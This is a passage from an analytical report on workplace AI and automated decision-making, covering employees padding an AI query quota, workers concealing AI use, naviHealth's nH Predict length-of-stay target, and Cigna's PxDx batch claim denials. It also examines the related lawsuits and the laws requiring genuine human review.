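Allowing each branch its own trend raises the estimated fall in work-related queries from 2.7 to 8.7 and makes it marginally significant. Repeated or off-task queries then account for 73% of the total fall instead of 90%. The drop in repeated or off-task queries appeared in every check, but the claim that work-related queries stayed steady is less certain.

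The sales result comes from more than 500 people in only eight branches. It held when any one branch was removed and in a statistical test designed for small numbers of branches (p = 0.031). The size of the effect is harder to explain, because sales staff sent about 30 fewer queries a month, which would save them only half an hour at a minute each. In the paper's correlations, each repeated or off-task query is associated with 0.025% lower sales, so 28 fewer such queries would correspond to a gain of about 0.7%, a tenth of the estimate.

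Those correlations may understate the damage. Gong and colleagues suggest that the month-end rush to fill the quota may have crowded out regular sales work, though they acknowledge that they can't separate the possible mechanisms with their data. Some other change in the same branches might also explain part of the gain. An employer can't assume that relaxing its own AI target would raise sales by 7%. The study also doesn't show whether a target of 200 queries was better than no target, because the mandate began everywhere at once.

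### Padding and motive

Employees sent the 200 queries without fulfilling the purpose of the requirement, much as the multitask model would predict. We can infer little about their character from this, because they did what the notice required. People in Schweitzer and colleagues' word game falsely claimed successes, whereas an employee who asked the assistant the same question thirty times made no false report.

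Padding might have served customers, since a salesperson who thought the tool useless for the next day's hospital visit could meet part of the quota with a few minutes of meaningless queries and spend the rest of the afternoon preparing. A lazy colleague could leave the same log, so the log can't be used to tell their motives apart. Dislike of AI doesn't explain the padding, because employees who had tried the assistant before the company required it cut about 38 repeated or off-task queries a month when the target fell, compared with 23 among everyone else.

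Gong and colleagues did not measure ethical conduct or harm to clients, or observe whether anyone acted on the assistant's answers. A query quota also doesn't directly reward accepting a wrong answer, since the nurse could send her 200 queries and reject every reply. But at a minute each, the queries would take her more than three hours a month, enough time to check 13 files properly, and the checking cost c would rise for the remaining files.

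The case shows how quickly ordinary staff learn to meet a requirement they see little point in. A nominal review meets a requirement in much the same way, but a patient may be harmed as a result.

### Pressure to use AI and distrust of people who do

More than half of about 2,000 workers in a 2026 survey said AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same time, according to CIO Dive. WalkMe, which published the survey, sells software that helps companies get staff to adopt new tools, so it benefits when employers worry about adoption. In another survey, by the careers company ResumeTemplates, 31% of workers said their workload had grown since their employer introduced AI, and 16% said it had shrunk. AI may not be the cause of the heavier workloads. ResumeTemplates' career strategist points to years of layoffs that have left fewer people to do the work, according to In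 Business' *Artificial Intelligence, Workload, and Productivity Expectations*.

Pressure may also distort what managers hear. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them. Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026) reports that leaders think AI is working far better than their staff think it is, and that this gap nearly doubles inside large organisations. If lying is common, it could partly explain the gap. An executive at MedTech who watched only the query count would also have overestimated how well AI was working.

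Yet the same managers may think less of someone who uses AI. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues tested this in six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 392 full-time managers played a game for real money. Other participants had each written a social media post and reported how many minutes it took. The managers never saw the posts. They learned only whether detection software had classified a post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarised, then chose whether to rely on the reported time or pay to verify it.

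A manager earned $1.50 by relying on an honest report and nothing by relying on an exaggerated one. Verifying left the manager with $1.00. The probability that a manager would rely on the report was 68% when the worker had written the post, 24% when an AI had, and 11% when the worker had plagiarised it.

The fall from 68% to 24% could reflect a much smaller fall in managers' trust. If q is the chance that a report is honest, a manager who cares only about the money should rely on it when 1.50q > 1.00, which means q is above two-thirds. A manager whose estimate slips from 70% to 60% therefore switches from relying to verifying. The reports were also about time, and because an AI can write a post in seconds, an AI user's claim to have spent twenty minutes on one is less believable whatever the worker's character. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because managers also gave AI users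 lower ratings on standard survey measures of trust.

An explicit company policy of encouraging AI was the only factor that made the penalty statistically insignificant. A mandate like MedTech's might therefore protect staff from this suspicion. The risk seems greater where a company sends conflicting signals about AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-written internal messages after employees flooded her with them.

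Conflicting signals give workers a reason to use AI secretly. In the thirteen experiments of *The transparency dilemma*, people who disclosed their use of AI lost trust, but those exposed by someone else lost more. Workers who hide their use can still lose less trust on average than those who disclose it, if exposure is unlikely enough. For example, if exposure loses them twice as much trust as disclosure, they lose less on average by hiding whenever the chance of exposure is below one in two.

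The available measurements of concealment rely on workers' own admissions. Euronews (2026) reported research by the company Use.AI in which 39% of workers admitted submitting AI-assisted work without saying so, and 30% said they had let others praise them for work done largely by AI. Most workplaces don't require disclosure, so many of these workers broke no rule.

Meyers and colleagues fear that secret use of AI will grow, according to the German report *Laut Studie* (2026). WalkMe's survey found that employees had largely stopped a different deception, pretending to know more about AI than they do, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Workers are lying less about AI*. Workers may still be misleading their employers about how much they use AI, some by exaggerating their use and others by hiding it. Hale's *Employees are faking using AI at work to impress their bosses* (2026) appeared a month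 before Cawley's *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses* (2026).

None of these surveys shows that a supervisor's distrust causes concealment. A researcher could test this by randomly varying what supervisors say about AI, then comparing the AI use that workers report with their tool logs.

Hiding AI use could also defeat a second check. If the nurse lets an AI assistant summarise file 17 and presents the summary as her own reading, the doctor who countersigns the denial has no reason to suspect that nobody has opened the physiotherapist's note.

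## naviHealth's target for keeping patients to the predicted stay

naviHealth, an American company that manages care for health insurers, had a target that affected how long patients could stay in a nursing home. Managers compared the length of each patient's stay with a computer's prediction and expected staff to keep the two close.

Ross and Herman (2023) uncovered the target in a series for the health news site STAT, using internal documents and interviews with staff. NaviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled. UnitedHealth Group, the largest seller of these plans, bought naviHealth in May 2020. The plans pay for nursing-home care while a patient recovers from an illness or operation, so shorter stays save the insurer money.

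### Who predicts, who approves and who denies

The prediction comes from a tool called nH Predict. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of six million past patients and uses their records to estimate how many days the new patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and when they should leave. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

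The database records how long people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some patients leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A tool that learns from their stays will predict short stays for similar patients.

NaviHealth's own denials could have the same effect. If a patient goes home on day 17 because payment has stopped, and her stay enters the database, it looks like another 17-day recovery. NaviHealth has not disclosed enough about its data to show whether this happens. Enforcing the prediction would also make the tool look accurate, because more patients would leave on the day it predicted.

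Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president, described the staff's roles in a sworn declaration filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). A coordinator reviews each stay periodically and can approve more days. If she can't establish that the patient still meets Medicare's criteria, she refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician. Only a medical director can deny payment. At naviHealth, the nurse with file 17 would decide whether to refer the file to a medical director.

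Coordinators told STAT that physicians refused most of their requests for longer stays. STAT's sources also said that in 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physicians were ending coverage for patients whom the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics.

Other internal rules stopped frontline staff from approving rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents. Staff had to send those requests to physicians, who almost always refused, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth disputed this and said the cases needed a physician because they were complicated. It dropped the rules in November 2023. Druga was describing the arrangements in 2026, so some of the disagreement may reflect changes in between.

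### The arithmetic of 1%

In 2022, naviHealth told coordinators to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023, it lowered the limit to less than 1%. The limit applied to the combined stays of all of a coordinator's patients. If the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to be under 101 days to meet the 2023 target.

Suppose one of the ten patients needs five extra days. The total rises to 105, so the coordinator has to save four days across the other nine stays to meet the target. This doesn't have to hurt anyone if the predictions are right on average, because some patients will be ready to leave early and their unused days will cover those who need longer.

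The predictions may also be too short on average. If the ten patients need 106 days in total, the coordinator can meet the target only if patients lose five days of care they need. Extra time for one patient then comes out of the others' time, so even a coordinator who cares about all ten has a reason to refuse it.

A coordinator could also miss the target through bad luck. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary around a 17-day prediction with a standard deviation of eight days, a figure invented for this example. A coordinator with 27 patients at a time would handle about 48 in a month. Even if every patient left at exactly the right time, she would go over the 1% limit in about 44% of months and 30% of years. Recovery times vary enough that a single coordinator's monthly result would be a poor measure of her work. Across a company with hundreds of thousands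 of stays a year, good and bad luck would nearly cancel out.

The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which patients quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If a patient with a 17-day prediction returns to hospital after three days, the coordinator may gain 14 days to use for other patients. The new target may therefore have been easier to meet than the drop from 3% to 1% suggests. It may also have rewarded coordinators when a patient's recovery went badly.

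A presentation that STAT obtained gave monthly results for a group of coordinators. They met the target early in 2023 but had gone over it by the summer. The target was therefore achievable, at least for a while, but the results don't show whether anyone lost care they needed.

### What the staff knew

The coordinator responsible for the man with the broken shoulder had 27 patients, and had as many as 40 in one recent week. In an eight-hour day, that allows about 18 minutes for each of 27 patients, or 12 minutes for each of 40, and this time also has to cover meetings, records and calls to families. The coordinator told STAT it was impossible to do all of this properly, so some mistakes at naviHealth were probably failures of attention.

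Staff also described times when they had noticed the problem. The same coordinator doubted the 17-day prediction as soon as it appeared. The employees who complained in 2021 had already recorded that their patients weren't ready to leave. A former reviewer of patient records felt like part of a machine for "grinding out savings".

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, told STAT about a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery. When his predicted discharge date arrived, he could not manage the stairs at home. Lynch's manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. The nursing home's rehabilitation director replied that the man was not safe on stairs and that they would not teach him to do it. Lynch felt terrible about asking. She also said Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay, so a denial might have been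 legally correct even though she thought it wrong to send him home.

Supervisors pressured coordinators to keep to the predicted stay. They asked why patients had stayed past the predicted date, and if a coordinator kept seeking exceptions, they asked whether she needed retraining. They also tracked appeals. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that she had too many and asking whether she had found out why her patients appealed.

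A coordinator can reduce appeals by approving more days for patients who need them, but that makes the length-of-stay target harder to meet. Persuading patients not to appeal reduces the number of appeals without adding days. One former coordinator refused to ask patients why they had appealed because asking seemed "almost like a threat". NaviHealth said it asked so that it could learn about unresolved problems and improve its service.

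NaviHealth put Lynch on a performance plan and dismissed her in the spring of 2023. She said the reasons included missing the length-of-stay target and filing paperwork late, which she blamed on her caseload. So her dismissal doesn't prove that naviHealth would fire someone over the target alone, but other former staff also believed they could lose their jobs for missing it.

These coordinators followed the tool despite knowing of evidence against it, as people do in strong automation bias, but often they didn't trust the tool more than the evidence. Several found nH Predict useful for understanding what patients needed but objected to how managers used it. The coordinators followed it because of the consequences of overriding it, which could include losing their jobs.

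The current and former employees STAT interviewed gave no sign that the target had weakened their concern for patients. But there were perhaps ten of them, and the company now has about 2,000 coordinators and similar reviewers. People who still felt troubled were probably more willing to talk to a reporter than people who had stopped caring. The interviews show that some staff acted against their own judgement, but not how common this was.

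The physicians may have known less about the patients than the coordinators did. When employees complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of the complaint and that it trained physicians to read every document.

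By a rough estimate from staffing figures, naviHealth's physicians have about 18 minutes to decide when a stay should end. The company now has about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and 122 medical directors. If each coordinator has 27 patients who stay for 17 days, and a physician decides when every stay ends, each physician makes about 27 decisions per working day. Eighteen minutes could be enough for a short file but not for one of 300 pages. Physicians also review requests for admission, which would leave them less time, but some stays may end without their involvement.

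If the complaint was accurate, the coordinator knew the patient was not ready, but the decision belonged to a physician who had not read her notes. Lynch told angry families that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision. This was true, but it would have reassured them only if the physician had examined the case.

### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth told STAT it was false that naviHealth used a tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. It described nH Predict as a guide that helps families and nursing homes plan the care patients will need during and after their stay. It said medical directors make any decision to deny payment, using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. NaviHealth also said that it offers to talk to those caring for a patient before denying payment and that patients can appeal.

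NaviHealth's spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. If coordinators missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look into why, but they would not apply the target to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. UnitedHealth said it considered many aspects of a clinician's work, above all its overall quality and the support the clinician gave people.

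In court, UnitedHealth Group added that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews but set the dates using their own clinical judgement. It also said it had agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

Even if much of this is true, the target could still lead to more denials by pushing coordinators to refer more cases to physicians. Suppose 100 patients are approaching their predicted discharge dates, coordinators refer 20 of them, and physicians deny 80% of those referred. Sixteen patients lose payment. If pressure to meet the target makes coordinators refer 40 patients and the denial rate stays the same, 32 lose payment, even though no physician has seen the target. Careful physicians would probably approve more of the additional cases, so the denial rate should fall. Records of referrals and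 decisions from before and after naviHealth tightened the target could help show whether it did.

UnitedHealth's lawyers cited Druga's declaration to support their claim that medical directors had never relied on nH Predict when denying a request for admission, but Druga said only that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care. She also disclosed that, from 2019 until May 2023, naviHealth's procedure was to run an nH Predict report when referring an admission request to a medical director. The medical directors could have ignored these reports, but the declaration does not establish that they all did.

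In 2019, before UnitedHealth bought the company, naviHealth's tool predicted a 16.6-day nursing home stay for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. According to Ross and Herman, a naviHealth medical director mentioned that figure when arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". This was one patient at an insurer other than UnitedHealth, but her case shows how a physician could make the formal decision and still give weight to the prediction.

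### The case for shorter stays

NaviHealth's founders were responding to decades in which nursing homes made money by keeping patients as long as possible and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most people would rather recover at home, where their risk of infection is also lower. A former coordinator who acknowledged the company's financial motive still supported the algorithm for this reason. If a planning tool prompts someone to arrange home care or install a ramp in time, a patient can leave earlier and be no worse off.

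Patrick Conway, who oversaw naviHealth for UnitedHealth, and his co-authors reported in 2022 that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20% per episode of care. But an insurer saves as much by cutting an unnecessary day as by cutting one the patient needed. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare how often similar patients fell, returned to hospital or lost the ability to care for themselves after shorter and longer stays. NaviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study that compared the tool's discharge dates with what happened to patients.

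The presentation of coordinators' results that STAT saw covered length of stay, the number of patients each coordinator managed, and how many of them the coordinator spoke to in person or by phone. STAT's account mentions no measure of how patients did after they left. UnitedHealth says it also assesses quality, but, as in the multitask model, a coordinator could reasonably focus most on the results that supervisors raised with her every month.

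### The Senate inquiry and the Lokken lawsuit

In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on denials by Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) notes. The increase alone isn't enough to determine how much the tool contributed, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and software at the same time. The 1% target came later, so it could not have started the rise. Some of the additional denials may have been for care that patients didn't need.

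The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. Lokken was a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who had broken his leg and ankle. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who lost benefits under a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan because of nH Predict.

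In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he let two claims based on the insurance contract continue. UnitedHealth had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the remaining claims concerned whether its alleged use of artificial intelligence broke that commitment.

The contract claims raise a narrower question than whether the target harmed patients. If a physician approved every denial but examined few of the files, UnitedHealth could argue that a physician had made each decision, as the contract promised. The plaintiffs could answer that members had paid for a physician's judgement and received only a nominal review. Federal rules have required individual assessment since 2024, but the judge limited these claims to breaches of UnitedHealth's own documents.

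UnitedHealth also argued that coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny payment. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to produce records from November 2017 onward on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. She refused a broader request for the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. The records could show whether Lynch's experience was typical and whether supervisors treated the target as one measure among several.

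UnitedHealth must also identify the coordinators and medical directors involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs could then question staff who had not volunteered to speak or been chosen by a reporter.

The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans, because they would not have paid as much if they had known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. UnitedHealth wanted to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which generally prevents customers from suing for damages over a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that they had disclosed their theory years earlier and that the defence came too late. Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September.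 Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) added it and again denied the central allegations.

No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to proceed as a class action and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Both dates may have moved, because in September Elkins extended one of the plaintiffs' deadlines and asked the parties to propose other changes.

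### Why 90% is not the tool's error rate

In their complaint, the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of denials were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients did. According to Potter, the complaint is the source of the 90% error rate that many posts about the lawsuit attribute to nH Predict.

The share of appealed denials that are overturned can't be used as the error rate for all denials. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them and reviewers overturn 90. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if the 900 unchallenged denials were all correct, to 99%, if they were all mistaken. If patients appealed only 0.2% of denials and reviewers overturned the same proportion, the range would be 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials as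 a whole. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, and their denials could be among the worst.

The 0.2% figure also can't be the share of all rehabilitation cut-offs that patients appeal. In 2022, Medicare's contractors received more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against such cut-offs across all Medicare Advantage insurers. If those were 0.2% of the total, insurers would have cut off rehabilitation more than 113 million times that year, in a program with about 31 million members. The plaintiffs' figure may refer to a wider group of patients or denials.

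Whether reviewers overturn a denial can also depend on how long a family keeps appealing. UnitedHealthcare's tool predicted a 15-day stay for Dolores Millam, whose doctor had ordered her to keep weight off her broken leg for at least six weeks. Her family lost two appeals against the decision to end payment, and if they had stopped there, the denial would have counted as correct. They continued, and a judge ruled that the insurer must pay in full. By then, the bill was almost $40,000.

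Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals and lost the third. He went home with a fever and returned to hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. A count of appeals would record his case as two mistaken denials and one correct one. The infection doesn't prove that the third denial broke Medicare's rules, but the count doesn't measure whether he was well enough to leave. A former coordinator said naviHealth almost always issued another denial soon after a patient won. NaviHealth said this could happen because an obstacle to going home had been removed or because it disagreed with the reviewer.

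A denial can also be wrongful when the prediction is accurate. The tool might correctly predict that similar patients stay 17 days on average, and a physician might then wrongly end coverage for someone who needs 25. To measure the tool's error, independent clinicians could take a random sample of patients and judge from their full records how long each needed to stay, without seeing the prediction. The March order excuses UnitedHealth from handing over nH Predict's data and source code but requires it to produce documents that analyze the tool, which could include any internal tests of its accuracy.

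## Cigna's batch denials and the laws that require human review

Physicians at Cigna, a large American health insurer, signed some denials 50 at a time, while NaviHealth's physicians had perhaps 18 minutes to decide whether a nursing-home stay should end. The investigative newsroom ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum described Cigna's practice in March 2023, using internal records and interviews with former Cigna doctors and executives.

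Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company keeps a list of the diagnoses that it thinks justify each test or treatment. After a test, the doctor's office bills Cigna, using one code for the test and another for the diagnosis. If the two codes match on the list, the software approves payment. If they don't, it sends the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors, who signs the denial along with many others. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

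### 100 hours for 300,000 denials

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica took the average from Cigna's documents and did not publish the calculation. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases, so the average is probably the total recorded time divided by the number of denials. That total would be about 100 hours.

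If the average of 1.2 seconds per claim is right, the doctors can have read only a tiny share of the files, though it doesn't prove that every denial went unread. A doctor could reach that average by signing a batch of 50 claims in one minute, or by reading one file in every thousand for 20 minutes and signing the rest unseen.

Cigna has since told a court that the figure is inaccurate, but the number of denials per doctor independently supports much the same conclusion. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 claims in the same two months. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about these numbers.

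None of this shows how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that a congressional letter to Cigna cited a different group of denials, refusals to approve treatment in advance, of which about 80% were overturned. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so even a complete record of appeals would provide little evidence about the rest.

### Why nobody opened the files

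Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that Cigna used to pay many small claims because reviewing them cost more than paying. Ordinarily, a nurse screened the claim and a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. PxDx lowered the cost of denying claims for inexpensive tests.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, it paid every claim for the test without looking at the patient's file. Cigna estimated in a presentation that PxDx would turn down more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. It added the test to the list. If an ordinary review costs $200, reviewing those 17,800 claims would cost about $3.6 million, which is more than Cigna would save by denying them.

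A law that forced doctors to read every file might therefore lead insurers to pay small claims again instead of hiring more doctors. Patients who needed the tests would gain, as would some who didn't, and everyone who pays premiums would share the cost. Muney defended PxDx by saying that it blocked unneeded and even harmful care.

According to former employees, Cigna designed the job so that no one needed to open a file, and two former doctors called the system unfair to patients. The doctors who signed these batches hadn't missed a note in the file, as the nurse might have with file 17, and they didn't have to know that a particular denial was wrong. A better screen or a stronger conscience would have changed little unless the doctors had also been willing to refuse the work.

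### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests, using "software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)" to match codes. The company told Healthcare Finance News that the software automatically pays the vast majority of claims it checks. About 1% of all Cigna's claims are denied through PxDx, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm to reject claims*. That may still affect many people, since 300,000 denials in two months would come to 1.8 million a year.

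Cigna also pointed out that PxDx is used after treatment, so it can't stop a patient from getting it. A denial can still leave the patient with the bill, although Cigna says its contracts generally stop doctors in its network from passing the cost on.

*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit over PxDx. In it, Cigna says its medical directors did review the claims, looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information, and could then approve the denial. Cigna says they could do this quickly because it had already based its coverage policies on medical research.

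This argument is better than the one about the word "algorithm", because medical judgement can go into writing a rule, and a clerk or a computer can then apply it more consistently than a tired doctor would. But Cigna also concedes a good deal by making it. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an algorithm, but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. According to the plaintiffs, Cigna's insurance policies promised that a medical director would make that decision.

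### The Kisting-Leung ruling

Six patients brought the lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in California. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of it proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025).

Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd rejected this argument. He wrote that interpreting the promise as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of a California law under which only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

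At this stage a judge decides only whether the claims are plausible, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains, so Drozd made no findings about what Cigna did. He took the 1.2-second figure from the complaint. He dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. The surviving claims mainly seek an order to stop the practice and the return of Cigna's gains from it.

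Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not pursue those claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that PxDx denials always come with a particular letter, and that Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs had never received that letter. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd found that PxDx had not reviewed their insurance claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common difficulty in such lawsuits. Patients usually cannot see how an insurer reached a denial.

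By August 2026, two of the six plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the two sides asked for deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to apply for class-action status and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. The parties are sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*.

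### What a human reviewer has to add

Drozd decided that pushing a button was not enough, but he did not have to decide what would be. Cigna's own account of its reviews helps to answer that question. If a doctor sees only the two codes and the policy that links them, and has to follow the policy, she must reach the same answer as the software. Spending ten minutes on the review would give the patient extra protection only against a fault in the program.

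To protect patients, a reviewer needs information that the software didn't use, such as the physiotherapist's note in file 17. She also needs time to read it and the power to go against the recommendation without being punished. These conditions don't guarantee a good decision, as one of Dopke's denials shows.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 for persistent bone pain. It confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, stating in a letter signed by Dopke that the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, a doctor at an outside company reviewed his medical record and found that the test had been justified, and Cigna paid the bill.

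The second doctor gave a reason specific to van Terheyden's records, so somebody had apparently looked at them. Unlike the second doctor, the outside doctor did not work for Cigna. This is only one case, but it suggests that a legal duty to read the file would not be enough if the reader's employer still preferred a particular answer.

A regulator also needs a way to tell whether reviewers are really reviewing. A low override rate doesn't prove that they aren't, because a careful doctor would rarely override a tool that was nearly always right. The rate becomes informative when someone independently knows how often the tool is wrong. If 5% of its denials are wrong, a doctor who catches every error should override about 50 in 1,000, and a doctor who overrides none is not catching the errors.

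An insurer could directly measure how well its medical directors catch wrongful denials by having independent doctors identify 50 and slipping them into the normal queue. If the directors signed 48 of them, their review would be protecting almost no patients, however much time they logged.

### What four laws require

**Medicare Advantage.** Since January 2024, a federal rule has required private Medicare plans to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the patient's circumstances, including medical history, clinical notes and the treating doctor's recommendations. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare explained that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. The agency later proposed more safeguards for AI but left them out of the rule it finalised in April 2025.

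California's SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the patient's history, the patient's individual circumstances and the requesting provider's recommendation. The law covers AI, algorithms and any "other software tool", so Cigna could not avoid the law by renaming PxDx. It also covers reviews after treatment.

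But SB 1120 can't cover everyone in California. Many employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, generally stops states from regulating those plans as insurance. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, adds that the remedies under ERISA are notoriously limited. ERISA exempts the plans that states provide to their own employees, so states have more freedom to regulate those. Golvala (2026), in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*, reports that Connecticut announced AI rules for its state employee plans in September 2026.

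**The EU AI Act.** Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of "automation bias". Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits.

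PxDx would probably fall outside the Act. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only applies rules written entirely by people, and Cigna describes PxDx as simple code matching. The Act's list of high-risk uses also does not mention private insurers' decisions on claims, though it covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions for some contracts, for decisions authorised by law and for explicit consent. A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision.

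The EU Court of Justice made that harder on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving a poor score for her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made any decision, and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

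The judgment still stands. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when companies may use fully automated decisions.

| Law | When it applies | Time per case, targets and pay | Protection for overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | Since January 2024 | No limits | None |
| California's SB 1120 | Since January 2025 | No limits | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From December 2027 | "Support" might include time; nothing on targets or pay | Authority to override, but no specific protection from dismissal |
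| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Since May 2018; judgment in December 2023 | No limits, but a target could be evidence that staff rely strongly on a score | None |

The two American laws deal best with missing information. Under either law, a doctor who had seen only two codes would struggle to show that she had considered the patient's circumstances. But a manager could formally comply by putting the whole file on her screen without changing her quota.

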